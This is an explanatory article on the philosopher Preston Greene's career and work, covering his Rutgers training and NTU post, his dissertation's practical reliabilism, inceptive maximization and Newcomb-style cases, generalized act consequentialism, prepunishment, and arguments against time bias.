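# Preston Greene: Career and Philosophical Work

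## Who is Preston Greene, and where has he studied and worked?

Preston Greene is a philosopher who writes about rational choice, ethics, and whether it makes sense to care about when a pleasure or pain happens. He earned his doctorate at Rutgers University in New Jersey in 2013 and joined Nanyang Technological University (NTU) in Singapore as an assistant professor the same year. In 2019 he presented one of his arguments to a general audience in a *New York Times* essay, which warned against experiments that might reveal whether our world is a computer simulation.

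Much of Greene's work is in decision theory, the study of "what it means to act rationally in a risky world", as Timothy Luke Williamson, a philosopher at Columbia University, puts it on his own page. The field's central quantity is expected utility, the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. An option with a one in four chance of an outcome worth 100, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of 25. Someone who maximizes expected utility would choose it over a certain 20 but not over a certain 30. Greene also works on consequentialism, the family of moral theories on which the rightness of an act depends solely on its actual or expected consequences. The two subjects share many methods, since a consequentialist can do the same calculation with everyone's welfare instead of her own.

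### Education

According to the vita on the last page of Greene's dissertation, *Rationality and Success* (2013), he graduated *summa cum laude* from the University of California at Santa Cruz in 2006 with a B.A. in philosophy and theater arts. He was a teaching assistant in the Rutgers philosophy department from 2009 to 2011 and received his Ph.D. in 2013. Andy Egan directed the dissertation, and Ruth Chang, Holly Smith and Brian Weatherson sat on the committee. In the acknowledgements, Greene says he owes the most to Egan and mentions Egan's generosity over "my last three years at Rutgers".

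Greene earned his doctorate at Rutgers University, and a report that he trained at the University of Notre Dame is wrong. The mistake may have arisen because Meghan Sullivan, his co-author on two publications, is at Notre Dame. Sullivan also studied at Rutgers, and the university's list of philosophy doctorates and job placements includes her under 2011, with a dissertation on the metaphysics of time and a first post at Notre Dame. Greene was already teaching at Rutgers in 2009, so the two overlapped there, and he thanks her in his dissertation for comments and support. Benjamin Levinstein, another later co-author, received his Rutgers doctorate in the same year as Greene.

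### The dissertation

In *Rationality and Success*, Greene argues that a decision or preference is rational if it is of a kind that reliably brings about what we value, given what the agent believes. By that standard, the special weight that most theories give to the present is a defect, because it makes people who follow those theories less successful than they could be.

Greene models his view on reliabilism in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light, rather than guesswork. Greene wants the same kind of test for action, with value in place of truth, and he calls the resulting view practical reliabilism. A test of actual results would be too harsh, because a woman who takes a pill that she has every reason to think will cure her headache acts rationally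 even if the pill is a dud. Greene therefore holds that a good way of deciding tends to produce good outcomes when the agent combines it with accurate beliefs. Whether the beliefs are accurate is a separate question that belongs to epistemology.

He leaves the goals open. An egoist who wants money and a utilitarian who wants global happiness can both ask which way of making decisions will best achieve their goals. He remarks that this makes the dissertation somewhat like a self-help book, except that its generality "promises less practical use than most self-help books".

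Greene contrasts this method with one he calls axiomatic. An axiomatic theorist starts from principles that seem obvious in the abstract, such as the principle that one should choose whatever is best at the time of decision, and derives a full theory from them. She then asks how people who live by the theory fare. If they fare badly, she keeps the axioms and concludes that rational people sometimes do worse than irrational ones. Greene thinks she has the order backwards. He applies his own test to choice and arrives at *inceptive maximization*, a rule to follow the plan that was best at the beginning. He also applies it to preferences and concludes that whether a pleasure lies in the past or the future should make no difference in itself.

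Neither result is intuitive, and Greene admits that they "might still strike us as bizarre". He also grants that there are reasons to favor each method. To choose between them, he turns in the last chapter to methodological naturalism, by which he means that a concept of rationality should help us explain and predict what we observe. He argues that people who follow unreliable norms tend to get bad results, which give them an incentive to change. Given enough time and enough variety in people's circumstances, reliable norms should therefore spread and displace unreliable ones, whatever anyone thinks of the norms in the abstract. Greene builds on the philosopher Peter Railton, who made much the same argument in 1986 about the habit of taking suitable means to one's ends. Railton argued that people who lack this habit defeat themselves, and so come under pressure to acquire it. Greene suggests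 that one could even test this by exposing large numbers of agents to the same situations and comparing how they do.

If this is right, rationality exists independently of our judgments about it. Greene thinks this refutes noncognitivism, the view that claims about what is rational express attitudes rather than state facts. He believes the axiomatic theorist is far more vulnerable to noncognitivism, because a norm that has no effect on how anyone's life goes could, as far as we can observe, be a product of the attitudes of its time.

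Greene acknowledges limits to the prediction. The pressure exists only where the two kinds of theory recommend different acts, and he allows that such situations may have been too rare so far to change how people reason. He expects them to become more common as technology makes people easier to predict. False beliefs can also outweigh the advantage of a good decision rule, so the effect should be clearest among well-informed agents.

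A defender of the axiomatic method can accept every forecast about who will end up better off and still deny that it settles who is rational, because she thinks the world sometimes rewards irrationality. Greene's reply works only for someone who already agrees that a concept of rationality is justified only if it helps explain and predict things. Many philosophers who work on norms do not share this substantial commitment. The dissertation is more persuasive as an account of what a success-based standard would require than as a proof that we must adopt one.

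### Singapore, and after

The vita has Greene at NTU from 2013, as an assistant professor in the School of Humanities and Social Sciences, and the Rutgers list marks the job as tenure-track. His papers place him there for the next decade. He gave NTU as his affiliation in *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (2018), and again in 2021 when Greene, Latham and colleagues published *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse*. The latest such line dates from March 2024, in a correction by Greene, Latham and colleagues (2024) to their paper *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*. (The correction concerned a co-author's name and address.)

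By June 2026 Greene was not among the philosophers on Nanyang Technological University's *Faculty Members* page. He had presumably left by then, but none of these records gives a departure date, a promotion beyond assistant professor or a later post, and where he works now is unknown. His entry on the Rutgers list shows no job after NTU, although many of his contemporaries have a "present position" listed beside their first one. The NTU department's page on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, also suggests that he left, because it collects recent papers by the department's members and includes neither of the two that Greene published in 2024. This is weak evidence, since such directories are often incomplete. The address line of March 2024 doesn't prove that he was still teaching in Singapore that spring either, because an author's printed address can be out of date.

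### Fields and publications

Short descriptions of Greene tend to give his fields as decision theory, ethics and philosophy of science. His PhilPeople profile lists his specializations as philosophy of action, meta-ethics (the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true), normative ethics, and social and political philosophy. It lists his other interests as epistemology, applied ethics and philosophy of social science. Only ethics clearly matches. The profile doesn't mention decision theory, but the subject appears throughout his publications, starting with his dissertation, so it is fair to include it. "Philosophy of science" fits less well, because he lists only the philosophy of social science, and his closest work to the natural sciences is the paper on simulations, in which he asks whether certain physics experiments are safe.

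His first journal article, *When Is a Belief True Because of Luck?*, appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2013 and concerns knowledge. Someone who glances at a stopped clock just when it happens to show the right time has a true belief, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time, because she was lucky. Virtue epistemologists hold that knowledge requires *apt* belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's intellectual abilities and not because of luck. Greene points out in the abstract on PhilArchive, an open archive of philosophy papers, that this definition is of little use until we can tell when a belief is true because of luck, which he tries to explain. In both this article and his dissertation, Greene tries to separate the success that a person's way of thinking tends to produce from success that comes by chance.

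He published slowly over the following years, mostly on themes from the dissertation. He and Sullivan turned the case against caring when pleasures and pains happen into *Against Time Bias*, which appeared in *Ethics* in 2015. *Value in Very Long Lives* (2017) discusses whether a much longer life would be worth having. His chapter *Success-First Decision Theories* (2018), in a Cambridge volume edited by Arif Ahmed, takes up the dissertation's question about choice. He and Levinstein wrote *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides* (2020), in which they try to make room within consequentialism for the question "What if everybody did that?" Two papers on punishing people for crimes they have not yet committed followed in 2021 and 2022.

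More than half of the papers on his profile date from those two years, because he was working with Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and James Norton on experiments about how people feel about past and future pleasures and pains. Latham and Miller were at the University of Sydney and Norton was at the University of Iceland when *On Preferring that Overall, Things are Worse* appeared. The Australian Research Council helped fund the work. Experiments made sense because philosophers on both sides of the argument over time bias had been relying on claims about what people prefer, which can be tested.

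Going by the author lists on PhilArchive, Greene published eight papers with Latham and Miller between 2021 and 2024. Norton joined them on seven, and Alex Holcombe was a fifth author on one of those seven. Christian Tarsney and Hannah Tierney joined the group on an overview of the debate, *Bias Towards the Future* (2022). That year Greene also wrote a second piece with Sullivan, a chapter on using meditative traditions to detect biases in our intuitions about what it takes for a person to persist through time.

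He also continued to write alone. In *Social bias, not time bias* (2024), he discusses economists who give less weight to the welfare of future generations, and argues that people who do this are responding to social distance rather than distance in time. *We Will All Live Forever*, forthcoming in the *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, questions the common secular assumption that people die when their bodies stop functioning.

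Michael Nielsen of the University of Sydney replaced Norton for the latest of the experimental papers, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* (2024). The group turned to a new subject and studied whether people with no training in philosophy choose as causal decision theorists recommend, by picking the act they expect to cause the best results.

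## How does Greene think a rational agent should choose?

Greene's work on choice grew out of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you arrived, a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, forecast your choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both.

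According to evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about the results. You weight each outcome by its probability given that you perform the act. Suppose each dollar counts as one unit of utility. If you take one box, there is a 99% chance that the predictor foresaw this, so the expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If you take both, you get $1,001,000 in the 1% of cases where he was wrong and $1,000 in the rest, so the expected utility is $10,010 + $990 = $11,000. An evidential theorist therefore takes one box.

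Causal decision theorists look only at what your choice would cause. The predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and your choice can't change that. If *p* is the probability you assign to the million being there, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more. This is true whatever *p* is, so a causal theorist takes both, even though she knows that she will probably leave with $1,000 and that people who take one box usually leave with a million.

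A causal theorist can admit that she would be happier to hear that she had taken one box, because she distinguishes between what she would be glad to learn about her own choice and what she should choose. According to its summary on PhilArchive, the 2024 study of non-philosophers by Greene, Latham and colleagues aimed partly to find out whether people who lean towards the causal view draw this distinction without prompting or earlier education. Popular opinion matters most to theorists who defend a principle because it seems obvious. Greene judges principles by their results, so a majority on either side would not settle the question for him.

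### The hitchhiker and the open box

In the second chapter of his dissertation, Greene argues that philosophers had been discussing Newcomb's problem for years under other names, although it can look too artificial to matter. In one example, from Derek Parfit, a man's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only other driver around will take him home for a reward that the man can't pay until they arrive. Greene puts the reward at $1,000 and the value of the rescue at $1,000,000. The man cares only about getting home and keeping his money, and he has no way to bind himself to pay. Once he is home, paying would gain him nothing, so if he always does what is best at the moment of choice, he will keep the money. A driver who realizes this will leave him in the desert.

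Parfit assumes that the man is "transparent", meaning that he can't lie convincingly about what he believes. David Gauthier and John Broome told similar stories in which others can detect a person's dispositions or intentions. Greene thinks all three mistook a useful clue for what matters. The driver wants to know whether the man will pay, so his sincere belief that he will doesn't help her if he is sure to change his mind at his front door. Greene therefore defines transparency as susceptibility to reliable prediction. He supposes that a man who would pay has a 90% chance of rescue and a man who wouldn't has a 10% chance. The payer can then expect 0.9 × $999,000 = $899,100, and the non-payer 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000.

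This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the opaque box is already open. When the man decides whether to pay the $1,000, he is at home and knows that the driver expected him to pay. An evidential theorist would keep the money, as a causal theorist would, because her choice gives her no evidence about a prediction she already knows. The driver would foresee this and leave either of them behind.

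Greene thinks such cases are common, because tenure committees, parole boards and future spouses all act on forecasts of what we will do. The forecasts needn't be very accurate. With $1,000,000 and $1,000 at stake, people who give up the smaller sum do better on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. A person can also be the predictor of her own choices. A runner who can't face her usual four laps of the park may promise herself that she will stop after three, but the promise won't get her to start if she expects to change her mind after the third lap and run another.

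### Causal, but from the beginning

Greene sides with the causal theorists on how to calculate expected utility. An evidential theorist knows that if she looked, she would take both boxes whether she saw a million or nothing. Greene finds it unacceptable that she should take only one because she hasn't looked.

He also cites a medical example. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a brain lesion that develops at random causes both lung cancer and a taste for smoking, so that 90% of people with the lesion smoke and only 10% of people without it do. Evidential reasoning seems to imply that you should abstain, because smoking would be bad news, even though abstaining can't remove the lesion. (Some evidential theorists reply that your craving would already have told you whether you have it, so the act itself brings no further news.)

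Greene rejects the assumption, shared by causal and evidential theorists, that you should choose whatever has the greatest expected utility at the moment of choice. Under inceptive maximization, you should instead do whatever belongs to the plan that had the greatest expected utility at the beginning. Before the driver makes her prediction, a plan to pay raises the stranded man's chance of rescue, so he should pay. A plan to take one box likewise raises the chance of finding a million in it. A plan not to smoke doesn't affect the lesion, so you may as well smoke.

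| Case | Evidential | Causal | Inceptive maximization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | Both | One box |
| Hitchhiker, once home | Keep the $1,000 | Keep the $1,000 | Pay |
| Smoking lesion | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |

You ask which plan would have been best if you had considered it at the beginning, even if you made no plan then, and you can use what you have learned since. If the man finds out on the way home that the driver was guessing, he no longer has a reason to pay. Edward McClennen had earlier proposed that people should keep the resolutions they have actually made. Someone who first hears of the predictor when she is standing in front of the boxes has made no resolution, so McClennen's rule would leave her with $1,000.

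Greene argues that the agent should judge plans from a starting point earlier than every relevant prediction. To show why going back before only one prediction isn't enough, he adds an earlier predictor, who gives $1,000,000,000 to people he expects to take the $1,000. Between the two predictions, the best plan is to refuse the $1,000, but before both of them the best plan is to take it, because the billion is worth far more than the million. Greene considers starting from the agent's birth but leans towards the beginning of everything, since it seems arbitrary to count a prediction made just after birth but not one made just before.

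The rule can require an agent to let himself be killed, as in Parfit's example of two people on a desert island. One has a bomb and makes the other work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim frees himself by becoming someone who would ignore any threat, and because he is transparent, the threats stop. Then the bomber, who always carries out his threats, has a memory lapse and threatens to kill them both unless he is given a coconut. If ignoring threats was the best plan from the beginning, an inceptive maximizer must keep the coconut and die. Parfit concludes that refusing is irrational, though it may have been rational to become someone who refuses.

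Greene replies that our intuitions change when we step back from a single vivid case. He imagines artificial intelligence researchers who make their robot's decision algorithm public, so that anyone can predict what it will do. They would be unlikely to choose an algorithm that soon gets the robot destroyed, and he thinks it natural to call the successful robot the more rational one. He also suspects that emotion drives the opposite intuition, because Broome, who defends it, says he could make his example more convincing by making the act nastier. Neither point answers Parfit, who already agrees that being a threat-ignorer can be beneficial, and people can judge without strong emotion that the victim gains nothing by dying for a coconut.

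### Judging a theory by its results

Greene accepts this drawback because, as a practical reliabilist, he judges norms by the value they tend to produce. Suppose a friend at a gambling table grants that a bet maximizes expected utility and asks why he should care. Greene thinks it would be strange to answer that refusing is incoherent, or that expected utility theory follows from intuitive axioms. He thinks the natural answer is that people who bet this way tend to win more, provided the game works as they believe it does.

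Greene (2018) turns this idea into a method in *Success-First Decision Theories*. He calls theories of rational choice "success-first" if they are justified by how well the agents who follow them can expect to do. He compares the decision theorist to a pharmacist testing a drug, except that the theorist runs her trials in thought. She changes one thing, holds fixed whatever that change doesn't affect, and works out the average result.

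In Newcomb's problem, if she changes the act and holds the prediction fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one. If she instead changes the agent's decision theory before the predictor makes his prediction, the prediction changes too. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, agents whose theory favors one box then average $990,000, and agents whose theory favors two average $11,000. The evidential theorist calculates the same averages, but here they measure the effects of following each theory.

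Nozick's original story describes your enormous confidence in the predictor but not whether the predictor is in fact reliable, so it doesn't settle who gets rich. Greene therefore tests decision theories under conditions in which the agent's probabilities match the real chances and her power to calculate is unlimited. He also excludes cases that reward or punish people for the theory they follow rather than for what they choose or would choose. A demon who kills causal theorists is no evidence against causal decision theory, just as a flu treatment doesn't fail because someone poisons the patients who receive it.

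Evidential theorists get rich in the standard problem, and they ask causal theorists, "Why ain'cha rich?" Greene denies that getting rich there vindicates their theory, because the success doesn't generalize. When the boxes are open, evidential theorists also take both and end up as poor as causal theorists, so someone with a better theory could ask them the same question.

The strongest causalist reply is that the predictor rewards irrationality, so getting the money doesn't show that a choice was rational. David Lewis wrote that causal theorists end up without the money because "the riches were reserved for the irrational", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper said much the same. Greene answers that the predictor pays people for taking one box, whatever their reasons. In the dissertation, he describes a causal theorist who would suffer so badly from cheating his rescuer that paying is best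 for him even at the moment of choice. Paying is therefore rational by the causalists' own standard, and the driver still rescues him.

Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne instead blame the agent's inability to bind herself in advance. Greene points out that a sufficiently charming causal theorist could also persuade the driver to take her out of the desert, yet nobody would say that the driver punishes the others for lacking charm.

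These answers rebut the slogan but not the position behind it. A causal theorist can still say that rational people do badly in Newcomb's problem, and Greene thinks she should say so. The two sides then disagree about whether to judge acts or theories. No trial can settle this, because each side can run its own trial and get the result it expected. Greene's reason for judging theories is that it would be odd for rationality to hold people back once we have set aside false beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Newcomb's Problem*, most of the other contributors to the volume take the orthodox view that rationality applies first to choices, while Greene and Chrisoula Andreou explore the view that it applies first to dispositions to choose.

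In the chapter, Greene also retreats from his dissertation by starting the trial at the point when an agent can adopt a decision theory. If the prediction came before her birth, he says, the trial tests whatever produced her and not her own rationality, so there is no longer any reason to go back to the beginning of everything. He doesn't propose inceptive maximization, and he finds none of the success-first theories he examines entirely satisfactory. He suggests that a newer theory, functional decision theory, might solve a problem that defeats one of them.

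### "What if everybody did that?"

Functional decision theory became the basis of Greene's work with Levinstein on ethics. Its followers choose as if they were deciding what their decision procedure will output everywhere it runs. In *Act Consequentialism without Free Rides*, Greene and Levinstein (2020) illustrate the theory with the example of Aomame, who plays a game against her psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $5, and if both defect, each gets $1. If only one defects, the defector gets $10 and the other gets nothing.

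Aomame can't influence her twin, and she gets more by defecting whatever the twin does, so a causal theorist would defect. But her twin reasons the same way, so they both defect and get $1 each. A functional decision theorist thinks of the two players as computers running the same program. If Aomame's program outputs "cooperate", her twin's does too, so she cooperates. Even if the players aren't exactly alike, cooperating earns more on average at these stakes as long as the chance that their choices match is above 10 in 14, or about 71%.

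The ethical problem concerns act consequentialism, the view that an act is right if its real or expected consequences are at least as good as those of any alternative. Molly thinks Stephen would make a better president than Leopold, but her vote almost certainly won't decide the election, and getting to the polls is a nuisance. The consequences seem better if she stays home. Yet many people would ask Molly, "What if everybody did that?", because Stephen would lose if all his supporters reasoned this way.

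Rule consequentialists answer by evaluating rules instead of acts. Brad Hooker holds that an act is wrong if the best moral code forbids it, and he picks the best code by asking what would happen if 90% of each new generation internalized it. He avoids 100% because a code for a population without offenders would need no rules about punishing them. Greene and Levinstein object that the 90% figure is arbitrary. They add that Molly wants to know what doing her part in this election requires, not what to teach the next generation.

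Their own theory, generalized act consequentialism, still evaluates acts but uses functional decision theory to calculate their expected consequences. Molly asks what would happen if everyone who decides as she does reached the same conclusion, and she votes if there are enough such people to affect the result. Evidential decision theory wouldn't always require her to vote. Once she is certain that the others will vote, her own vote gives her no more evidence about theirs, so she could stay at home.

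The theory also works well when circumstances change. On a quiet beach, a visitor may take a pebble as a memento. If she learns that crowds who will also want pebbles are coming, she should leave it. A rule consequentialist must either teach a complicated rule that covers both situations, which takes a lot of effort, or teach a simple one and risk the beach losing its pebbles.

Whether Molly should vote depends largely on whom she counts as similar to herself. If hardly anyone is, she may stay at home after all. Greene and Levinstein let the ethicist set the degree of similarity to fit her moral convictions. They consider this flexibility a virtue because the everyday question is vague about who "everybody" is. But a theorist who adjusts the degree to get the verdicts she wants is open to much the same complaint that they make about Hooker's 90%. They also acknowledge that the technical details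 of similarity still need work. For now, the theory is better as a description of how people like Molly reason than as a test of whether she must vote.

### Punishing people in advance

Greene's two papers on prepunishment also involve predictions. Prepunishment means punishing someone for a predicted crime that they will or would commit. In *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment*, Greene (2021) argues that consequentialists should object to it because the threat of prepunishment doesn't deter. Almost all philosophers have assumed that consequentialists have no grounds to object.

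Greene's example is a company called MegaTech, which predicts every Monday who would steal on Friday and fires them. Suppose you still have your job on Friday. You are alone in the vaults and realize you could take more than your salary without anyone noticing. Any firing would have happened on Monday, so you have nothing to fear from MegaTech and you take the money. A reliable predictor will foresee this, so MegaTech will fire you on Monday, even if you protest that you weren't planning to steal anything.

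Ordinary punishment comes after a crime and because of it, so it gives you a reason to hold back when you are tempted. At MegaTech, you have already been punished or not by the time you are tempted, just as the predictor has already decided about the million. Greene concludes that a legal system that used only prepunishment would tend to make the "grudgingly compliant" more disposed to crime. That is a serious problem for consequentialists, who regard deterrence as a primary purpose of punishment. Greene expects artificial intelligence and other technologies to create more opportunities for prepunishment.

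The argument holds for people who do what is best at the moment of choice. An inceptive maximizer would see that a plan to stay honest protects her job and would leave the money alone on Friday. Greene's objection therefore assumes that people do not choose as his dissertation says they should. If reliable norms spread as he predicted there, prepunishment would begin to deter.

In *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, Greene (2022) argues that prepunishment already happens. He claims that supposedly imaginary cases, including those in Philip K. Dick's story "The Minority Report", are equivalent to some real punishments for attempted crimes. When police stop a would-be killer before he has hurt anyone, a court may imprison him partly for what he would have done next. One could reply that he has already done wrong by setting out to kill, but this difference shrinks the earlier the police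 step in.

Many philosophers believe prepunishment is wrong. If they are right, Greene thinks the law on attempts has to change. If prepunishment already exists, these philosophers can't claim that common sense is on their side. Another option is to accept prepunishment in principle. *What's wrong with prepunishment?* defends this option after examining several objections, including ones about desert and deterrence, but adds that the conditions that would make prepunishment permissible are unlikely ever to arise.

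## Does it matter when good and bad things happen, or that life ends?

Greene's dissertation applies its test of success to preferences as well as choices, and one of its main examples comes from Parfit. A man wakes up in hospital with no memory of the last few hours. He needs an operation that surgeons can't perform under anesthetic, and the staff give patients a drug afterwards to make them forget it. His nurse can't remember which of two patients he is. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, or he will have a one-hour operation later today. Parfit says he would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten-hour operation, although his life would then contain nine more hours of agony.

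This is an example of future bias, the preference for pleasures to be in the future and pains to be in the past. Near bias is the preference for pleasures to be sooner and pains to be later. Time neutrality is the view that an experience's timing should not in itself affect how much we prefer it. A time-neutral patient would hope for the one-hour operation. She could still choose a good meal tonight over the same meal next year if she thought the restaurant might close, because her reason would be the risk rather than the date.

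Economists tend to object to near bias only when it makes people inconsistent. An exponential discounter values a reward *V* that is *t* years away at *V*/(1 + *D*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *D* is her discount rate. If *D* is 0.5, $200 in three years is worth about $59 to her now, so she would rather have $100 today, and she makes the same choice if both payments are six years further away. Most people seem closer to hyperbolic discounting, which uses *V*/(1 + *Dt*). At the same rate, a hyperbolic discounter values $200 in three years at $80 and also takes the $100 today. But she values $100 in six years at $25 and $200 in nine years at about $36, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind six years later and takes the $100.

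Henry Sidgwick, John Rawls and many other philosophers reject near bias even when it is consistent. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, describes this as a rare point of agreement between Kantians and utilitarians. But he thinks Sidgwick was wrong to call equal concern for all parts of one's life common sense, because most people's preferences conflict with it. By contrast, few philosophers object to future bias, and some treat a theory as refuted if it implies that future bias is irrational. Greene and Sullivan (2015), in *Against Time Bias*, argue that this combination of views is untenable and that anyone who rejects near bias should be completely time-neutral.

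### Dinner on Monday

The obvious objection to near bias is that it is arbitrary. Thomas Nagel thought this objection also applied to caring more about yourself than about other people, which few of us would give up. In his dissertation, Greene answers with a point from David Brink. You get something back when you give up a small pleasure now for a larger one later, but usually not when you give it up for a stranger. Greene concludes that the real problem with near bias is that it makes people's lives go worse, as when they retire with too little money or put off the dentist until they need a root canal.

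Future bias looks harmless by this standard, because nobody can trade a future pleasure for a past one. Greene and Sullivan argue that it leads to bad planning anyway when people also want to avoid regret. By regret they mean preferring that you had done otherwise. They assume that if you know all the effects of your options, you may rationally avoid one that you know you will regret in favor of one that you know you will never regret. (The dissertation has a stronger principle, on which choosing the regrettable option would be irrational.)

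Jack wins a free meal at a fancy French restaurant on Monday morning and can have it on any of the next seven nights. Every night is equally convenient and the food will be equally good, so he goes on Monday. On Tuesday morning, because he is future-biased, he wishes he had picked one of the other six nights, so that he would still have the meal to look forward to. He would have the same regret after eating on any night except the last. To avoid regret, Jack therefore has to wait until the seventh night, although waiting does nothing to improve the meal. If the offer had no deadline and he lived forever, he might never eat it.

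Billy can have two cookies now or one cookie later. If he gives no weight to past pleasures, he will regret choosing the two cookies as soon as he has eaten them, because he could have had a cookie still to come. Once the time for the later cookie has passed, he won't care which he chose. Greene and Sullivan conclude that he can avoid regret only by taking the single cookie. By the same reasoning, he would have to give up ten cookies now for a morsel later.

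Giving past pleasures some weight doesn't help Billy much. At half weight, three eaten cookies count as one and a half, so he will regret having chosen them over two later ones. If the weight of a past pleasure faded gradually, he would be glad of the larger number for at least a short time after eating them, and every choice would involve some regret. But a patient who treated past pain this way would need to ask the nurse how long ago the ten-hour operation had ended before he knew what to hope for. He might prefer the coming operation if the past one had ended four hours earlier, but the past one if it had ended six hours earlier. Greene finds this absurd, and it is not the preference that made Parfit's example famous.

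The full argument is that future bias is irrational because people may rationally avoid regret they are sure to feel, future-biased people who do so will delay pleasures pointlessly or give up large ones for small ones, and such planning is irrational. According to Bnefsi's *Future Bias and Regret*, critics such as Dale Dorsey and Christian Tarsney question whether avoiding such regret is always permissible and whether the resulting plans are irrational. Dorsey's *Future‐Bias* (2017) offers a qualified defense of the bias.

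The cookie example is the weaker of the two. Podgorski (2025), in *Rationality and Time Bias*, points out that if Billy chooses the single cookie, he will regret it immediately, because both options are still in the future and he has picked the worse one. He will therefore regret either choice at some point. This leaves cases like Jack's, in which all the options are equally good, and Podgorski doesn't think waiting is so bad in those cases. Greene and Sullivan claim only that it is permissible to avoid regret, so Jack isn't required to wait.

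Bnefsi adds that Jack's regret is temporary. After the seventh night, every possible dinner is in the past and he no longer minds which one he had. Bnefsi thinks it is rational to avoid permanent regret but not always rational to avoid temporary regret. This reply works for Jack's week, but not for an offer that never expires, because there would always be a later dinner he could have had and his regret would never end.

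Podgorski also doubts that avoiding regret should outweigh everything else, and borrows an example from Richard Pettigrew. One pill makes you love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes you hate both, but hate the ice cream slightly less. You can take the first pill and eat sorbet, or take the second and eat ice cream. Only the second option avoids regret, but it means eating something you hate instead of something you love. Podgorski suggests that Greene and Sullivan could limit their principle to regrets that you already endorse. You don't now share the outlook of someone who hates sorbet, but if you are future-biased today, you arguably can't dismiss the same bias in yourself tomorrow. He thinks this would improve the argument, though Greene and Sullivan would need to explain what endorsing a preference involves.

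### Risk and pain

Tom Dougherty had already argued in 2011 that future bias leaves people who dislike risk worse off. In Greene's version of his case, you have an equal chance of a long treatment, with four hours of pain on Tuesday and two on Thursday, or a short one, with three hours on Thursday. Because you have mild amnesia, you still won't know on Wednesday which one you are having. On Monday you can take a blue pill that removes an hour of Thursday's pain if your treatment is long and adds an hour and a half if it is short. You take it because it makes the worst outcome less bad. By Wednesday you no longer care about Tuesday's pain, so the short treatment now looks worse. You therefore also take a red pill, which removes an hour of pain from the short treatment and adds an hour and a half to the long one. Together, the pills add half an hour of pain whichever treatment you are having.

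Greene thinks this argument is limited. On the standard account, people prefer a certain $10 to a 50% chance of $20 because the second $10 is worth less to them than the first. The second hour of pain is as bad as the first, so the standard account gives no reason to be cautious about pain. Podgorski replies that economists often use "utility" only to describe what people choose, so someone can avoid risks with pain without believing that two hours are more than twice as bad as one. Some people evidently do avoid such risks. *Is Future Bias just a Manifestation of the Temporal Value Asymmetry?* cites a 2023 study by David Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller in which about 25% of people were both risk-averse and future-biased, and made a series of choices that left them worse off.

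### Rules of thumb

If both biases are mistakes, we need to explain why nearly everyone makes them. Greene suggests that near bias began as a rough way to estimate probabilities. Distant rewards are usually less certain, and it is easier to care less about them than to work out the odds each time. We then still care less about them when they are just as likely as near ones. Suppose you book dental surgery for tomorrow because it would hurt more in a year, and the dentist postpones it at the last moment. You will probably feel relieved, but your relief doesn't show that the booking was a mistake.

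He explains future bias in a similar way. We can sometimes change the future but never the past, so our worry and excitement are more useful when directed at what is still to come. David Hume suggested much the same in the eighteenth century. On this account, Parfit's relief is no better evidence than the dental patient's.

To test the idea, Greene imagines a case where someone can change the past. Ben is a prisoner whose guards torment him daily. Each day God offers to erase yesterday's suffering if Ben will accept slightly more today. Because Ben is future-biased, he always refuses, so he suffers terribly every day when he could have avoided nearly all of it. Greene thinks future bias is less appealing in this case, which suggests that we care about control rather than time.

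Tarsney (2017), in *Thank goodness that's Newcomb*, uses a similar choice to reach a different conclusion. In Podgorski's retelling, a demon has given Tim thousands of electric shocks, and Tim has lost count. Tim can now accept or refuse one more. If he accepts, the demon will use a time machine to arrange for 10,000 earlier shocks, and if he refuses, for 10,005. Tarsney finds it reasonable to refuse. If he is right, future bias is still appealing even when we can control the past, and he argues that we therefore can't justify it as a useful rule of thumb about causes. Greene doesn't want to justify the bias, but his explanation of it is also weaker if it persists in such cases.

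The evidence gives Greene some support. In *Future bias in action* (2020), Latham, Tarsney and colleagues surveyed 1,462 people and found significantly less future bias when participants considered scenarios in which they could affect their own past experiences. However, explaining where a preference came from doesn't show that it is irrational. Our dislike of pain presumably also evolved because it was useful, and few people think we should get rid of it.

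Podgorski finds no positive justification for future bias. Some philosophers appeal to the passage of time, but on most theories of it the future is no more real than the past. Others point out that our present mental states affect our future selves and not our past ones. Podgorski replies that a teacher shapes her students' beliefs, as her own teachers shaped hers, but this hardly gives her a reason to care more about her students' welfare than about her teachers'. He is also pessimistic about the main arguments against time bias. Hume denied that we need reasons for our basic preferences. If he was right, both biases may be permissible, and Greene and Sullivan would have to rely on the claim that future bias leads to bad planning.

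### What people prefer

Greene and Sullivan had offered more evidence for their explanation. Suppose a friend on the other side of the world either had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour tomorrow. They thought we could easily imagine hoping that he will have the one hour tomorrow. If we are future-biased about ourselves but neutral about other people, whose pain affects us less, emotion is probably distorting our judgment. A 2008 experiment by Eugene Caruso, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson seemed to confirm this difference. Participants asked for 60% more pay for a boring data-entry job they would do in the future than for one they had already done, but they recommended the same pay for a stranger whether the job was past or future.

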